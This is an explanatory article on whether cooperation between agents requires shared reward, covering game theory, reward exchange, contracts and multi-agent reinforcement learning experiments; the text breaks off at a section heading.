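# Does cooperation between agents require shared reward?

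## What the question asks

Agents cooperate when they act in ways that leave them all better off than if each had acted on its own. An agent is anything that acts and for which things can go better or worse, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. Biologists, economists, philosophers and computer scientists have all tried to explain why agents cooperate when each could often gain by leaving the effort to others. One explanation is that cooperating agents share a reward, so that what is good for one counts as good for the others. Other explanations don't require a shared reward. The disagreement is partly about facts, but it also arises because people mean several things by "cooperation" and at least three by "shared reward".

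### Cooperation and kindness

Suppose three neighbours share a private lane that somebody has to clear when it snows. Anna clears it on Monday because she needs to get her car out. Her shovelling is cooperative behaviour because everyone on the lane gains, but next time she may well wait for someone else to start. Ben takes his turn whenever it snows, did the same where he lived before, and would do it with any new neighbour. He has a cooperative disposition, a stable tendency to act for joint benefit across partners and situations, though he may have it only because he expects others to take their turns. Clara is a poor cooperator who never clears the lane, but she clears the steps of a housebound stranger who will never find out who did it. She is showing kindness, which means acting for another's good without counting on a return. Ben may cooperate without being kind in this sense.

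Researchers in cooperative AI, which studies how machines and people can achieve joint gains, have defined several of these things. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) defines problems of cooperation as those in which agents seek to improve their welfare jointly. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) equates cooperative success with mutual gains, perhaps measured against a baseline without cooperation. Both definitions concern outcomes. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), which adapts the board game Diplomacy so that players also score points for their nations' welfare, defines cooperative capabilities as skills that help agents achieve the goals they share with others. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) gives examples of cooperative dispositions: helping strangers, reciprocating help, and taking an intrinsic interest in others achieving their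 goals. These examples cover both Ben, who habitually reciprocates, and Clara, who helps strangers.

*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines an agent's degree of cooperation as the weight the agent gives to the other party's reward, from 0 for full defection to 1 for full cooperation. This measure is simple and common in the literature, but it makes "cooperation requires valuing others' reward" true by definition. An agent with weight 0 that kept every agreement for fifty years, purely for the sake of future business, would count as a full defector. The same work also mentions measuring cooperativeness by how much reward the other player ends up with, which leaves open whether an agent must value others' reward to cooperate.

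No definition of a cooperative agent is generally accepted. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents*, a unit of its online curriculum, calls the formal definition tricky and still a subject of research. It also raises the practical difficulty that most people choosing an AI assistant would probably prefer one that protects their own interests over one that always puts the common good first.

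### Three meanings of "shared reward"

A reward is a number that measures how well things go for an agent. In machine learning, a programmer specifies the number, and training adjusts the agent to increase it. Agents can share a reward as a signal, a preference or a concept.

Agents have a shared reward signal when they receive the same reward, or fixed portions of one another's rewards. Examples include a sales team with a pooled bonus and the agents in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025), which were trained under a contract to exchange a set proportion of their future rewards.

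A social preference is a term in an agent's own objective that depends on how others are doing. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) distinguishes it from reward, which the paper treats as an agent's private signal of how good an experience was. For example, a donor may care a great deal about how a distant family fares without receiving any of that family's income.

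An agent has a concept of shared reward if it represents a good as something it and others have in common. Two business partners who think of the profit as "ours" have this concept.

An agent can have any of these without the others. A program on a team may receive the team's score at every step and learn to raise it without representing its teammates, because training uses the score exactly as it would use a private one. An embezzler understands what the firm's common profit is but doesn't want his colleagues to get their share. Access to another's reward is also separate from preferences about it. Many learning agents with social preferences have read their peers' rewards directly, as Mohamed and colleagues observe, but a person with the same preferences has to judge from the outside how others are doing.

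Cooperation can also occur without concepts. *The evolution of cooperation* (1981) sets out a model of cooperation based on reciprocity and applies it to organisms "whether bacteria or primates". It uses bacteria to illustrate that an organism can employ a strategy without a brain, as long as it responds to certain features of its surroundings. A computer program can be even simpler. If it cooperates on the first round and then copies its partner's last move, it only has to store that move, and two such programs will cooperate for as long as they play.

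Bacteria cooperate without a concept of shared reward, so cooperative behaviour does not require one. This result is narrow, though. Someone who thinks that shared concepts matter can accept it and reply that bacteria do not extend their cooperation to new kinds of partner and situation, and that nobody would call them kind.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

The title question is whether shared reward is necessary for cooperation, meaning that agents never cooperate without it. A separate question is whether shared reward is sufficient, meaning that agents always cooperate when they have it. A condition can be necessary without being sufficient. For example, a petrol car needs fuel to run, but a car with fuel still may not run because its battery is flat.

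One clear case of cooperation without shared reward would refute the claim that shared reward is necessary. The claim that it is sufficient fails if agents can share a reward and still not cooperate, as when two friends who want equally badly to meet go to different cafés. Finding that some agents cooperate without shared reward would not show that sharing is useless, because a condition can be neither necessary nor sufficient and still matter a good deal, as exercise does for a long life.

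The terms need to be defined in each form of the question. The claim that cooperative behaviour requires a shared signal is different from the claim that kindness requires a social preference. The second is much more plausible, since acting for another's good already seems to involve caring about it.

### Types of game and the Prisoner's Dilemma

Game theorists study this question using games, which are situations where what each agent gets depends on what the others do. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) sort games by their rewards in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*. In a common-reward game, all agents receive the same reward. In a zero-sum game, the rewards always add up to zero, so with two agents, one's gain is the other's loss. In a mixed-motive game, each agent has its own reward, and the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

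Most situations are not pure conflict, which is the only kind that rules out cooperation. Dafoe and colleagues cite a classification of the simplest games, with two players and two choices each, into 144 distinct types, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Common-reward games can test whether shared reward is sufficient for cooperation, but not whether it is necessary, because every player always has it. Necessity has to be tested in mixed-motive games, where the players' interests only partly align.

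The best-known mixed-motive game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In each cell below, A's payoff comes before B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A does better by defecting in both cases, and the same is true for B. If both players reason this way, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

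The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example of a social dilemma, which Willis and colleagues define by three conditions. First, the group as a whole does better whenever an agent switches to cooperation. In this game, the total rises from 5 to 6 if the other player cooperates, and from 2 to 5 if the other defects. Second, each agent can gain by defecting in some circumstances. Third, all agents prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, use a slightly different definition, which separates two reasons to defect. Greed is the temptation to defect against a cooperator, to get 5 instead of 3. Fear is the motive to defect against a defector, to get 1 instead of 0. A social dilemma needs only one of these, though the Prisoner's Dilemma has both.

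Both players prefer 3 each to 1 each, but this overlap in their interests is weaker than any of the three kinds of sharing described above. A receives none of B's payoff, need not care about it, and need not have any notion of a common good. If the overlap counted as shared reward, the claim that cooperation requires shared reward would be trivial, because cooperation is worthwhile only when there are joint gains.

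### Learning agents and three test games

Much of the recent evidence comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training programs by trial and error. At each step, an agent observes its environment, chooses an action and receives a reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to raise the expected sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. When several agents learn together, each agent's reward depends on what all of them do, and its environment keeps changing because the others are learning too. Researchers call agents independent learners when each trains separately on its own reward. These agents are "selfish" only in the sense that each is trained to maximise its own reward, without counting the rewards of others.

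Three games recur in this research. Mohamed and colleagues, who use all of them, describe what they demand as volunteering, labour and restraint.

**Escape Room** comes from *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020). Agents can leave through a door for a reward of 10, but the door opens only while enough others pull a lever, and each agent that pulls loses 1. (In the original version, an agent also loses 1 for changing position when too few agents pull.) In the version of Mohamed and colleagues, each agent chooses at every step to stay put, pull the lever or stand at the door, and at least half of the agents have to pull at once. With five agents, the best outcome is that three pull and two leave, for a total reward of 2 × 10 − 3 = 17. Independent learners get no reward, because pulling the lever benefits only other agents.

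The game fits the definition of a social dilemma a little awkwardly, because if all five agents pull the lever, each loses 1 and nobody is at the door, which is worse than doing nothing. Cooperation therefore has to mean taking fair turns at the lever over many rounds, which would earn each agent an average of 3.4. Agents willing to cooperate still have to agree on whose turn it is.

**Clean Up** is a public goods game, in which individuals give something up to provide a good that all can use. In the original rules, by Hughes and colleagues, agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. Waste builds up in a separate body of water, where it slows the growth of apples and, beyond a certain level, stops it. Each episode starts just past that level, so nobody can collect apples until somebody has cleaned. Cleaning earns no reward, and cleaners have to leave the orchard to do it, as *Melting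 Pot 2.0* (2022), a suite of such test games, states explicitly. An agent does best by staying among the apples while others clean, but if all agents stay there, the apples run out.

In **Commons Harvest**, by contrast, agents cooperate by leaving apples unpicked. An apple is again worth 1, and apples regrow faster where more of them are left nearby. Once a patch is bare, it stays bare until the episode ends. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) introduced the game in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* and began by training one agent alone. That agent learned to harvest sustainably, since it bore the whole loss when an apple failed to regrow. Groups of independent learners stripped the patches. At their low point in training, they gathered less than half as many apples per episode as they had at the start, when they moved at random.

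Their harvest later recovered because the agents learned to remove each other from play. In this version, an agent can fire a beam that takes another agent out for 25 steps, which left fewer of them to eat at any one time. The group's total harvest rose above its starting level through conflict, so a high total is poor evidence of cooperation unless one also looks at how the agents produced it.

The beam differs between versions, which makes results harder to compare. In *Kindness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), as in the experiments of Mohamed and colleagues, the agent that fires the beam loses 1 unit of reward and the agent it hits loses 50.

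### The main answers

Some hold that an agent cooperates, or is kind, only to the extent that another's reward is also a reward for it. Others think self-interest is enough if agents deal with each other repeatedly, receive payments or face retaliation. A third group thinks agents must care how others fare but don't need access to others' rewards, because they can judge others' situations from their own experience or just protect others' options. Some philosophers and economists think an agent that asks "what should we do?", or that can bind itself to an agreement, will do its part whether or not it values anyone else's reward.

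## How the division of reward leads agents to help or harm

An agent that receives a share of another's reward has a reason to help the other earn more. The larger the share, the stronger the reason, and we can work out with simple arithmetic when the agent will help, do nothing or do harm.

### The weight on another's reward

Suppose an agent tries to maximise its own reward plus the reward of one other agent multiplied by a weight, α (alpha). An act that lowers its own reward by c and raises the other's by b changes this total by αb − c, so the agent acts when αb is greater than c. If α is 0.5, for example, the agent will give up 2 units of reward for the other to gain 5, because 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, but it won't give up 2 for the other to gain 3.

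This rule holds whether the weight comes from the agent owning a stake in the other's income or from caring how the other fares.

If α is negative, the other's losses count as gains for the agent. An act that lowers the agent's own reward by 1 and the other's by 3 changes the agent's total by −1 − 3α, which is positive when α is below −1/3. Agents can have a negative α without any malice, for example when they are rewarded for outperforming each other. If a firm pays each of two salespeople according to how far their sales exceed the other's, each has an α of −1, and either can raise their lead by 2 by giving up one sale to make the other lose three.

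In a larger team, a salesperson gains less by sabotaging one colleague. If the firm pays each of n salespeople for their lead over the average of the others, the weight on each colleague is −1/(n − 1), which is −1/2 in a team of three and −1/3 in a team of four. Spending 1 to take 3 from one colleague is therefore profitable in a team of three, breaks even in a team of four and loses in a team of five. Spending 1 to take 3 from every colleague is profitable in a team of any size, because the average always falls by 3. If the firm instead gives a single prize for first place, someone just behind the leader has a strong motive to sabotage the leader, while someone far behind has almost none.

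### Reward exchange in the Prisoner's Dilemma

One simple way to give agents a stake in each other is reward exchange, in which each agent keeps a proportion s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. Willis and colleagues suggest it for fishing nations, which could exchange a proportion of their profits so that each has less to gain from overfishing. With n agents, agent i ends up with

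R′ᵢ = sRᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) · Σⱼ≠ᵢ Rⱼ

where Rᵢ is what agent i earned itself and the sum is what all the others earned. If s is 1, each agent keeps everything. If s is 1/n, all agents end up with the group's average, which amounts to a full team reward. To find α, divide the share that an agent gets of another's reward by the share that it keeps of its own: α = (1 − s)/((n − 1)s). This rises from 0 when agents keep everything to 1 under a full team reward.

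The table shows A's reward after the exchange in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Moves | s = 1 | s = 0.7 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A defects, B cooperates | 5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| A cooperates, B defects | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5s by defecting, so cooperation is better when s is below 0.6. If B defects, A gets 5(1 − s) by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so cooperation is better when s is below 0.8. Cooperation is therefore A's best choice whatever B does only if s is below 0.6. This limit is the game's self-interest level, s*, the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while cooperation remains its best choice. (At exactly 0.6, A is indifferent if B cooperates.)

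The αb rule gives the same answer. If B cooperates, cooperating lowers A's reward by 2, from 5 to 3, and raises B's by 3. α must therefore exceed 2/3, which is its value when two agents each keep 0.6 of their reward. If B defects, cooperating lowers A's reward by only 1 and raises B's by 4, so an α above 1/4 is enough.

If s is between 0.6 and 0.8, each agent wants to defect if the other cooperates and to cooperate if the other defects, as in the game of Chicken. A moderate amount of sharing can thus change the conflict from whether anyone cooperates to which agent does.

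The value of s* depends on the payoffs. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) uses a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, where s* is 0.75. In that game, cooperating always lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises the other's by 3, so α only has to exceed 1/3. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change s*. s* measures how far individual and group incentives diverge, and a high s* means that agents need only a small stake in each other to cooperate.

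### Group size and who affects whom

The same paper extends this game to larger groups. In one version, a player who defects gains 1, and a player who cooperates gives the others 3 in total, divided equally among them. With equal exchange, s* is 3/(3 + (n − 1)), which is 0.75 for two players, 0.6 for three, 0.25 for ten and about 0.03 for a hundred.

The α players need is 1/3 at every group size, because cooperating still means giving up 1 to yield 3. Members of a larger group don't have to care more about one another, but each has to give a stake to more people. In the group of a hundred, a player keeps 3/102 of its reward and gives 1/102 to each of the 99 others, so another's reward still counts a third as much as its own.

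Equal exchange is wasteful if a player's actions affect only a few others. Willis and colleagues therefore define a second measure, the general self-interest level, for agents who may give different proportions of their reward to different recipients. It is the largest share that every agent can keep under some arrangement that makes cooperation best for all. They calculate it for four patterns of influence, using the same payoffs.

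| Pattern | Who affects whom | General self-interest level |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclical | Each player affects one neighbour in a ring | 0.75 at any size |
| Circular | Each affects everyone, but half as much with each step away | Falls towards 0.43 |
| Symmetrical | Each affects everyone equally | Falls towards 0 |
| Tycoon | One player affects all the others, who affect only that player | Falls towards 0 |

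In the ring, each player's cooperation benefits only one neighbour, so only that neighbour has to give the player a share of its reward, and a quarter is enough. Adding players to the ring changes nothing for those already in it. The tycoon, by contrast, benefits from everyone's cooperation and has to give all of them a share, which leaves it with less as their number grows. Cooperation in a large group is therefore hard to achieve if some agent depends on the cooperation of many others, each of whom needs a share of that agent's reward, but not merely because the group is large.

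### Sharing in a subgroup and harm to outsiders

Sharing reward with only a few others works in these games because nobody outside the arrangement is harmed. Suppose instead that A can do something that lowers its own reward by 1, raises B's by 5 and lowers C's by 6. A and B together gain 4, but all three together lose 2.

If nobody shares, A refuses, because it would lose 1. If A and B pool their rewards and split them equally, A gains 2 and goes ahead. If all three pool their rewards, each loses 2/3, and A refuses again.

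Sharing reward within the pair therefore leads A to harm C, which it would not have done if it were purely selfish. A now counts B's reward as fully as its own and C's not at all. If A still counted B's reward in full, it would refuse only if it gave C's reward a weight of more than 4/6, or 2/3. Two factories with one owner are in the same position if the first can accept a small cost to help the second expand, and the expansion pollutes a village downstream. If they were separate firms, the first might never have helped. An observer who looked only at the pair would see excellent cooperation, so a claim that sharing makes agents cooperative has to specify who shares and whom their actions affect.

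### Reward exchange among learning agents

In the small games above, s* can be calculated from the payoffs, but in a game with thousands of steps, researchers have to estimate it by training agents. Willis and colleagues did this in 2025 with seven agents in Commons Harvest, where agents cooperate by leaving apples to regrow, and seven in Clean Up, where they cooperate by cleaning a river. They first trained the agents without sharing reward, starting with one and gradually adding the others. Then they lowered s step by step and looked for the largest value at which the group's total reward was statistically no worse than the best they measured. They ran the procedure five times from different random starting points.

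Before any sharing, groups of two to four agents in Commons Harvest kept the apples growing, but the harvest collapsed in groups of five to seven. An agent that takes an apple gets all of it but bears only part of the later loss, and that part shrinks as the group grows. Sharing rewards reversed the collapse. The group's total reward averaged 208 when agents kept 0.46 of their own rewards, 295 when they kept 0.33, and 540 when they kept 0.29. Willis and colleagues therefore put the threshold, s*, between 0.29 and 0.33. In Clean Up, the total rose from 3,646 when agents kept 0.33 to 4,613 when they kept 0.25, and the researchers put s* between 0.25 and 0.29.

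An agent that keeps 0.29 of its reward divides the rest among six others, so it still values its own reward more than any one of theirs. The agents began to cooperate fully when α, the value of another's apple relative to their own, reached somewhere between 0.33 and 0.4 in Commons Harvest, and between 0.4 and 0.5 in Clean Up. A full team reward has an α of 1. These agents needed to share a good deal, but they did not need to value others' rewards as much as their own.

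In one recorded Clean Up run, three agents that did not yet share reward cleaned the river at the start, left as soon as apples appeared, and came back only when the apples ran out. After training with reward exchange, one of the three cleaned full time. It picked no apples and got all its reward from its share of what the others picked.

The estimates are rough because they come from only five runs, and Willis and colleagues accept that more runs or longer training might shift the numbers slightly. When they started with agents that had trained alone and never competed for apples, the agents also learned to cooperate with a slightly larger s, though more slowly. How much sharing a group needs may therefore depend on how it behaved before.

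Sharing reward also did not solve every problem in Commons Harvest. Even at its best, the group of seven agents gathered less than a single agent did alone. A team reward removed the motive to overharvest, but the agents still got in each other's way. Under that reward, all seven would have done better if six had stood in an empty corner while the seventh harvested as it had learned to do alone.

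Willis and colleagues also tried a third game, Externality Mushrooms, with five agents, where sharing reward brought no gain. An agent that eats a red mushroom gets 1. A green mushroom gives 2, divided among all five agents, and a blue one gives 3, divided among the four that did not eat it. The eater immediately gets more from a red mushroom than from a green one, which gives it only 0.4. But eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green also gains later, when others eat the new green ones. They concluded that eating green benefits even an agent that cares only about its own reward.

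Agents that began training in a full group of five did not learn to eat green mushrooms and ate almost nothing but red ones, because the benefit of eating green arrived many steps later. Agents that trained in a gradually growing group did learn to eat green, probably because a green mushroom gives its eater more when fewer agents share it. These agents were already doing well when the researchers introduced reward exchange, and lowering s slightly reduced their total reward. The game was not a social dilemma, since the group did best when one agent defected. A group can do badly because its members misjudge their own interests, and sharing rewards does not necessarily correct this.

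### Why agents with a team reward may do nothing

Willis and colleagues also compared agents trained at s* with agents trained on a full team reward. Both groups learned to cooperate, but the agents trained at s* did best in both Commons Harvest and Clean Up. This is surprising because a team reward aligns every agent's interest exactly with the group's. They suggest that an agent learns more easily when it keeps more of its own reward, though they did not test this explanation separately.

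The difficulty is credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions led to a reward. Suppose one agent in a team of seven picks ten apples while another wanders about. Both receive the same reward, so training may reinforce the wandering as well as the picking. Such coincidences tend to cancel out over many episodes, but a large team produces many of them. Du and colleagues add that an agent struggles to tell whether its reward changed because its teammates tried something new or because of chance events in the environment. *Potential-based Credit Assignment for Cooperative RL-based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes the same problem in agents that test self-driving cars, where badly behaving agents collect rewards for the good work of others.

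Some agents that share a team reward stop contributing. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, call this the "lazy agent" problem. According to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), it can happen when one agent has already learned to do something useful. A second agent's clumsy first attempts may disrupt the first agent and lower the reward for both, so the second agent learns to keep out of the way.

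A lazy agent's motives fully match the team's, but it can't tell from the team's reward what to do. Unlike a person who shirks to save effort at colleagues' expense, it gains nothing by being idle and would earn more if it learned to contribute.

One remedy is to reward each agent according to its contribution to the total, so that a cleaner gets credit for the apples its cleaning made possible. Sunehag and colleagues instead kept the single team reward but trained a network to split the team's expected reward into a part for each agent, which improved results across a range of tests. The need for these remedies suggests that a shared reward is not sufficient for cooperation.

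### How self-interested agents can create sharing

In the experiments so far, researchers imposed the sharing. Self-interested agents can also choose to share, because giving away part of a reward can benefit the giver if it changes what the recipient does.

**Contracts.** In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent proposes a contract before the game, and any other agent can veto it. The contract sets payments that depend on what the agents do, but doesn't restrict their actions. In the paper's Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. Under the contract, a player who defects pays the other 1.5. A lone defector and the other player then each end up with −1.5, so cooperating is the best choice whatever the other player does. Both players accept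 the contract because they prefer the −1 from mutual cooperation to the −2 from mutual defection.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove more generally that when agents can observe everything in a game and have a wide enough choice of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the highest possible total reward. In an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. The equilibrium is subgame-perfect if this remains true at every stage of the game, which rules out threats that an agent would not carry out. In tests that included Clean Up and a harvesting game, their training method came close to or exceeded the total reward reached by a single controller controlling all the agents.

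The theorem guarantees a high total reward but not a fair division of it. The agent that proposes the contract can keep the whole gain by charging a fee for signing. In the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two players without a contract get 1 each. One of them could propose a contract that makes both cooperate, for 3 each, and charge the other a fee of 2. The proposer would then end up with 5 and its partner with 1, the same as the partner would get without a contract.

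**Traded shares.** Kölle, Matheis and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares*, let agents acquire stakes in each other's rewards. They used the same payoffs as Christoffersen and colleagues, and holding half of each other's rewards has exactly the same effect there as the fine of 1.5. They compared several arrangements over repeated rounds:

- Agents that kept their own rewards learned to defect.
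- Agents that had to split everything equally learned to cooperate.
- Agents that could choose in each round whether to share, with a split only if both agreed, learned to defect without sharing.
- Agents that could trade shares in steps of 50% learned to cooperate, but slowly, after first drifting towards mutual defection.
- Agents that could trade in steps of 10% also learned to cooperate, with about 40% of their own rewards and 60% of the other's.

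Being able to share reward was therefore not enough to make the agents cooperate. Trading may have worked better because a trade could be reversed only if both agents agreed, so neither could take back its stake just before defecting. The agents also exchanged more reward than they needed to. With these payoffs, cooperation is the best choice in a single round once each agent keeps less than two thirds of its own reward.

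In a small version of Clean Up, two agents chose at the start of each episode how much reward to keep, and the more cautious of the two choices applied to both. One agent learned to clean while the other gathered apples. Kölle and colleagues were unsure whether their results would remain stable.

**Gifts.** Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave ten agents in a harvesting game the option of sending a reward of 1 to any agents nearby. Some groups had a separate budget for gifts. In others, each gift reduced the giver's own reward by 1, and only these groups avoided the collapse of the harvest. Generosity explains only part of this result. Early in training, these agents chose many actions at random and so lost reward by making gifts by accident. Lupu and Precup think that the agents learned to fire at their neighbours, temporarily removing them from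 the game, partly because this left nobody in range to receive a gift. When apples later became scarce, the agents had already learned a way to reduce competition for them.

Gifts also appeared to encourage restraint for a time, but agents in all the groups eventually stopped giving, because each did best by accepting gifts and making none. The underlying weakness, according to Christoffersen and colleagues, is that the option of giving does not change which outcomes are equilibria. A gift does not oblige the recipient to do anything, whereas a contract makes the transfer depend on what the recipient does.

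**Learned incentives.** Yang and colleagues found a way for agents to influence each other with rewards without a contract. An ordinary learning agent has trouble discovering that giving rewards is useful, because the recipient changes its behaviour only after many rounds of training, long after the episode in which it received the reward. They therefore built agents that estimate how giving a reward will change what the recipient learns, and how that change will affect their own later reward. Each agent then adjusts the rewards it gives to increase its own reward, minus what it gives away.

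In Escape Room, where some agents have to pull a lever so that others can leave, pairs came close to the best possible total reward of 9, and groups of three came close to their best possible total of 8. In Clean Up, one agent cleaned while the other picked almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. None of these agents started with a share in the others' rewards or any concern for the other agents.

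This kind of influence can be one-sided. When Yang and colleagues paired one of their agents with an ordinary learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the ordinary learner cooperated and their agent defected. An incentive of just over 1 per round would be enough, since cooperating with a defector earns 1 less than defecting. The recipient would then be hardly better off than under mutual defection, much like an agent that signs a contract and hands over the whole gain as a fee. Yang and colleagues leave open how to stop agents from using incentives to exploit others.

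Learned payments can also fail when the scale of the rewards changes. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, found that the agents of Yang and colleagues cooperated under the original payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma but did much worse when all the payoffs were scaled up or down by the same factor, which leaves the dilemma unchanged. In their own method, an agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours, and the method then transfers the difference between that reward and a neighbour's recent average. If a lone defector gets 0 and its partner has been getting −3, the two in effect swap rewards, so defecting brings no advantage at any scale. Altmann and colleagues prove that this shifts incentives toward cooperation, but not that learning agents will always end up cooperating.

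### Who enforces the arrangement

An agent that has promised part of its reward may later have a motive to withhold it. In most of these experiments it can't, because the software changes the rewards directly. Christoffersen and colleagues note that their agents cannot break a contract, since the payments are part of the reward they learn to maximise.

Outside a simulation, something else has to make the agents keep their promises. Willis and colleagues (2023) list several possibilities. A concern for reputation may be enough where others will hear of a broken promise. People and companies can enforce a legal contract in court. A smart contract is computer code that makes the payment automatically once certain conditions are met. Artificial agents might also send programs to act for them, and the programs could inspect each other before the game to check that each will do what its owner agreed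 to.

Even with reliable enforcement, the agents need a common currency that they all value equally and a reason to sign the agreement. An agent that expects the other to cooperate anyway may do better by refusing. In the version of Chicken that Willis and colleagues use, an agent gets 4 by defecting against a cooperator but only 3 under an arrangement that makes both cooperate.

When agents sign a contract to share rewards, they don't yet have a stake in each other's rewards. Each signs because it expects to gain, or at least not to lose. The agreement is therefore already a joint act for mutual benefit, which the agents reach out of self-interest and with the help of whatever enforces the contract. Someone who holds that cooperation requires shared reward can still point out that the agents clean rivers and spare apples only once the contract gives them a stake.

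## The view that cooperation rests on valuing others' reward

Contracts, payments and traded shares can make self-interested agents cooperate as long as something enforces them. Those who think that cooperation rests on valuing others' reward point to encounters where people help each other without any such enforcement.

### Help that nobody can repay

A hiker on an empty trail sees a stranger's tent about to blow into a lake. The owner is away and will never learn who saved it. Pegging it down lowers the hiker's reward by c and raises the owner's by b. If she maximises only her own reward, she walks on however large b is. Reputation, punishment, contracts and repeated dealings can't alter this, because they work by changing the agent's own later reward, and here she gets none. Under the rule from the previous section, she helps only if αb is greater than c, which requires a positive α. If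 she reliably helps in cases like this, she must give some weight to the stranger's good.

This argument is strong, but it is narrower than the view it supports. It applies to kindness and to dispositions broad enough to include help that nobody repays, but not to Ben, who may shovel the lane only because he expects the others to take their turns. It also depends on the hiker maximising something. She might peg down the tent out of a habit she picked up among neighbours who return favours, or because she follows a rule, without weighing b against c. A defender can reply that a blind habit would not make her more willing to help when the stranger has more to lose, but a habit can also vary with how much the stranger has to lose.

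The closest laboratory test is the Dictator Game, in which one person decides, once and anonymously, how much of a sum of money to give to another. A purely self-interested player would give nothing. Hughes and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which most people gave between 10% and 50%.

People's preferences also seem to matter when both players have choices. In the Centipede Game, two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a pot or pass and let it grow. Self-interested players who reason backwards from the last turn would take at the first opportunity. Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) found in *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* that participants who departed from this reasoning showed stronger concern for others on a separate measure. This is a correlation, but it is what one would expect if concern for others helps people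 cooperate.

### Three ways to count another's reward

Researchers have modelled concern for others with several different formulas for an agent's utility, the total that the agent tries to maximise. The differences between these formulas matter for the question of whether cooperation requires shared reward.

**Prosocial reward** simply adds the other's reward to the agent's own. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, use

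U = (1 − p) × own reward + p × other's reward

where p is 0 for a selfish agent and 1 for a selfless one. Dividing p by 1 − p gives α, so a p of 0.5 means that the agent counts both rewards equally.

**Social value orientation** comes from social psychology. In the version of McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, it is an angle that expresses the ratio of others' average reward to the agent's own. At 0° the agent gets everything, at 45° it gets the same as the others, and at 90° the others get everything. Each agent has a target angle and pays a penalty for missing it:

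U = own reward − w × |target angle − actual angle|

where w sets the size of the penalty.

**Inequity aversion** is a model that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. An agent loses utility both when it has less than others and when it has more. For two agents,

U = own reward − e × (how far it is behind) − g × (how far it is ahead)

In larger groups, the agent averages these gaps over all the other agents. Hughes and colleagues loosely call the two penalties envy and guilt, which is where the letters e and g come from.

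The table applies the formulas to four outcomes, with p, e and g all set to 0.5, a target of 45°, and a penalty of 0.1 per degree.

| Own reward, other's reward | Selfish | Prosocial reward | Social value orientation | Inequity aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0 | 10 | 5 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6, 12 | 6 | 9 | 4.2 | 3 |
| 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A selfish agent prefers 10 for itself and nothing for the other, while the other three agents prefer 6 each. These three disagree about the third row, where the other agent gains 6 more and no one loses anything. The prosocial agent welcomes this. The other two would rather have 5 each, giving up 1 to make the other agent lose 7.

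Only the first formula values a common reward. The other two value the agent's own reward and a comparison. Even an agent with a target of 90° cares about a ratio. If it gets nothing itself, it hits its target whether the others get 1 or 100.

Inequity aversion can be restated as a weight, α, on the other's reward that is positive when the agent is ahead and negative when it is behind. When the agent is ahead, its utility is (1 − g) times its own reward plus g times the other's, so α is g/(1 − g). When it is behind, α is −e/(1 + e). With both penalties at 0.5, α is 1 when the agent is ahead and −1/3 when it is behind. The agent therefore values the other's reward as much as its own when it is ahead, but when it is behind it has as much reason to sabotage the other as a salesperson in the team of four described earlier.

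In the Dictator Game, each unit given lowers the giver's reward by 1 and raises the recipient's by 1. An agent with prosocial reward therefore gives nothing if α, its weight on the recipient's reward, is below 1, and everything if α is above 1. An inequity-averse agent gives exactly half if g, its aversion to being ahead, is above 0.5. The best-known evidence of one-shot giving therefore fits a dislike of being ahead better than a simple common reward, though neither formula explains why many people give something between nothing and half.

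### Prosocial agents in the Stag Hunt

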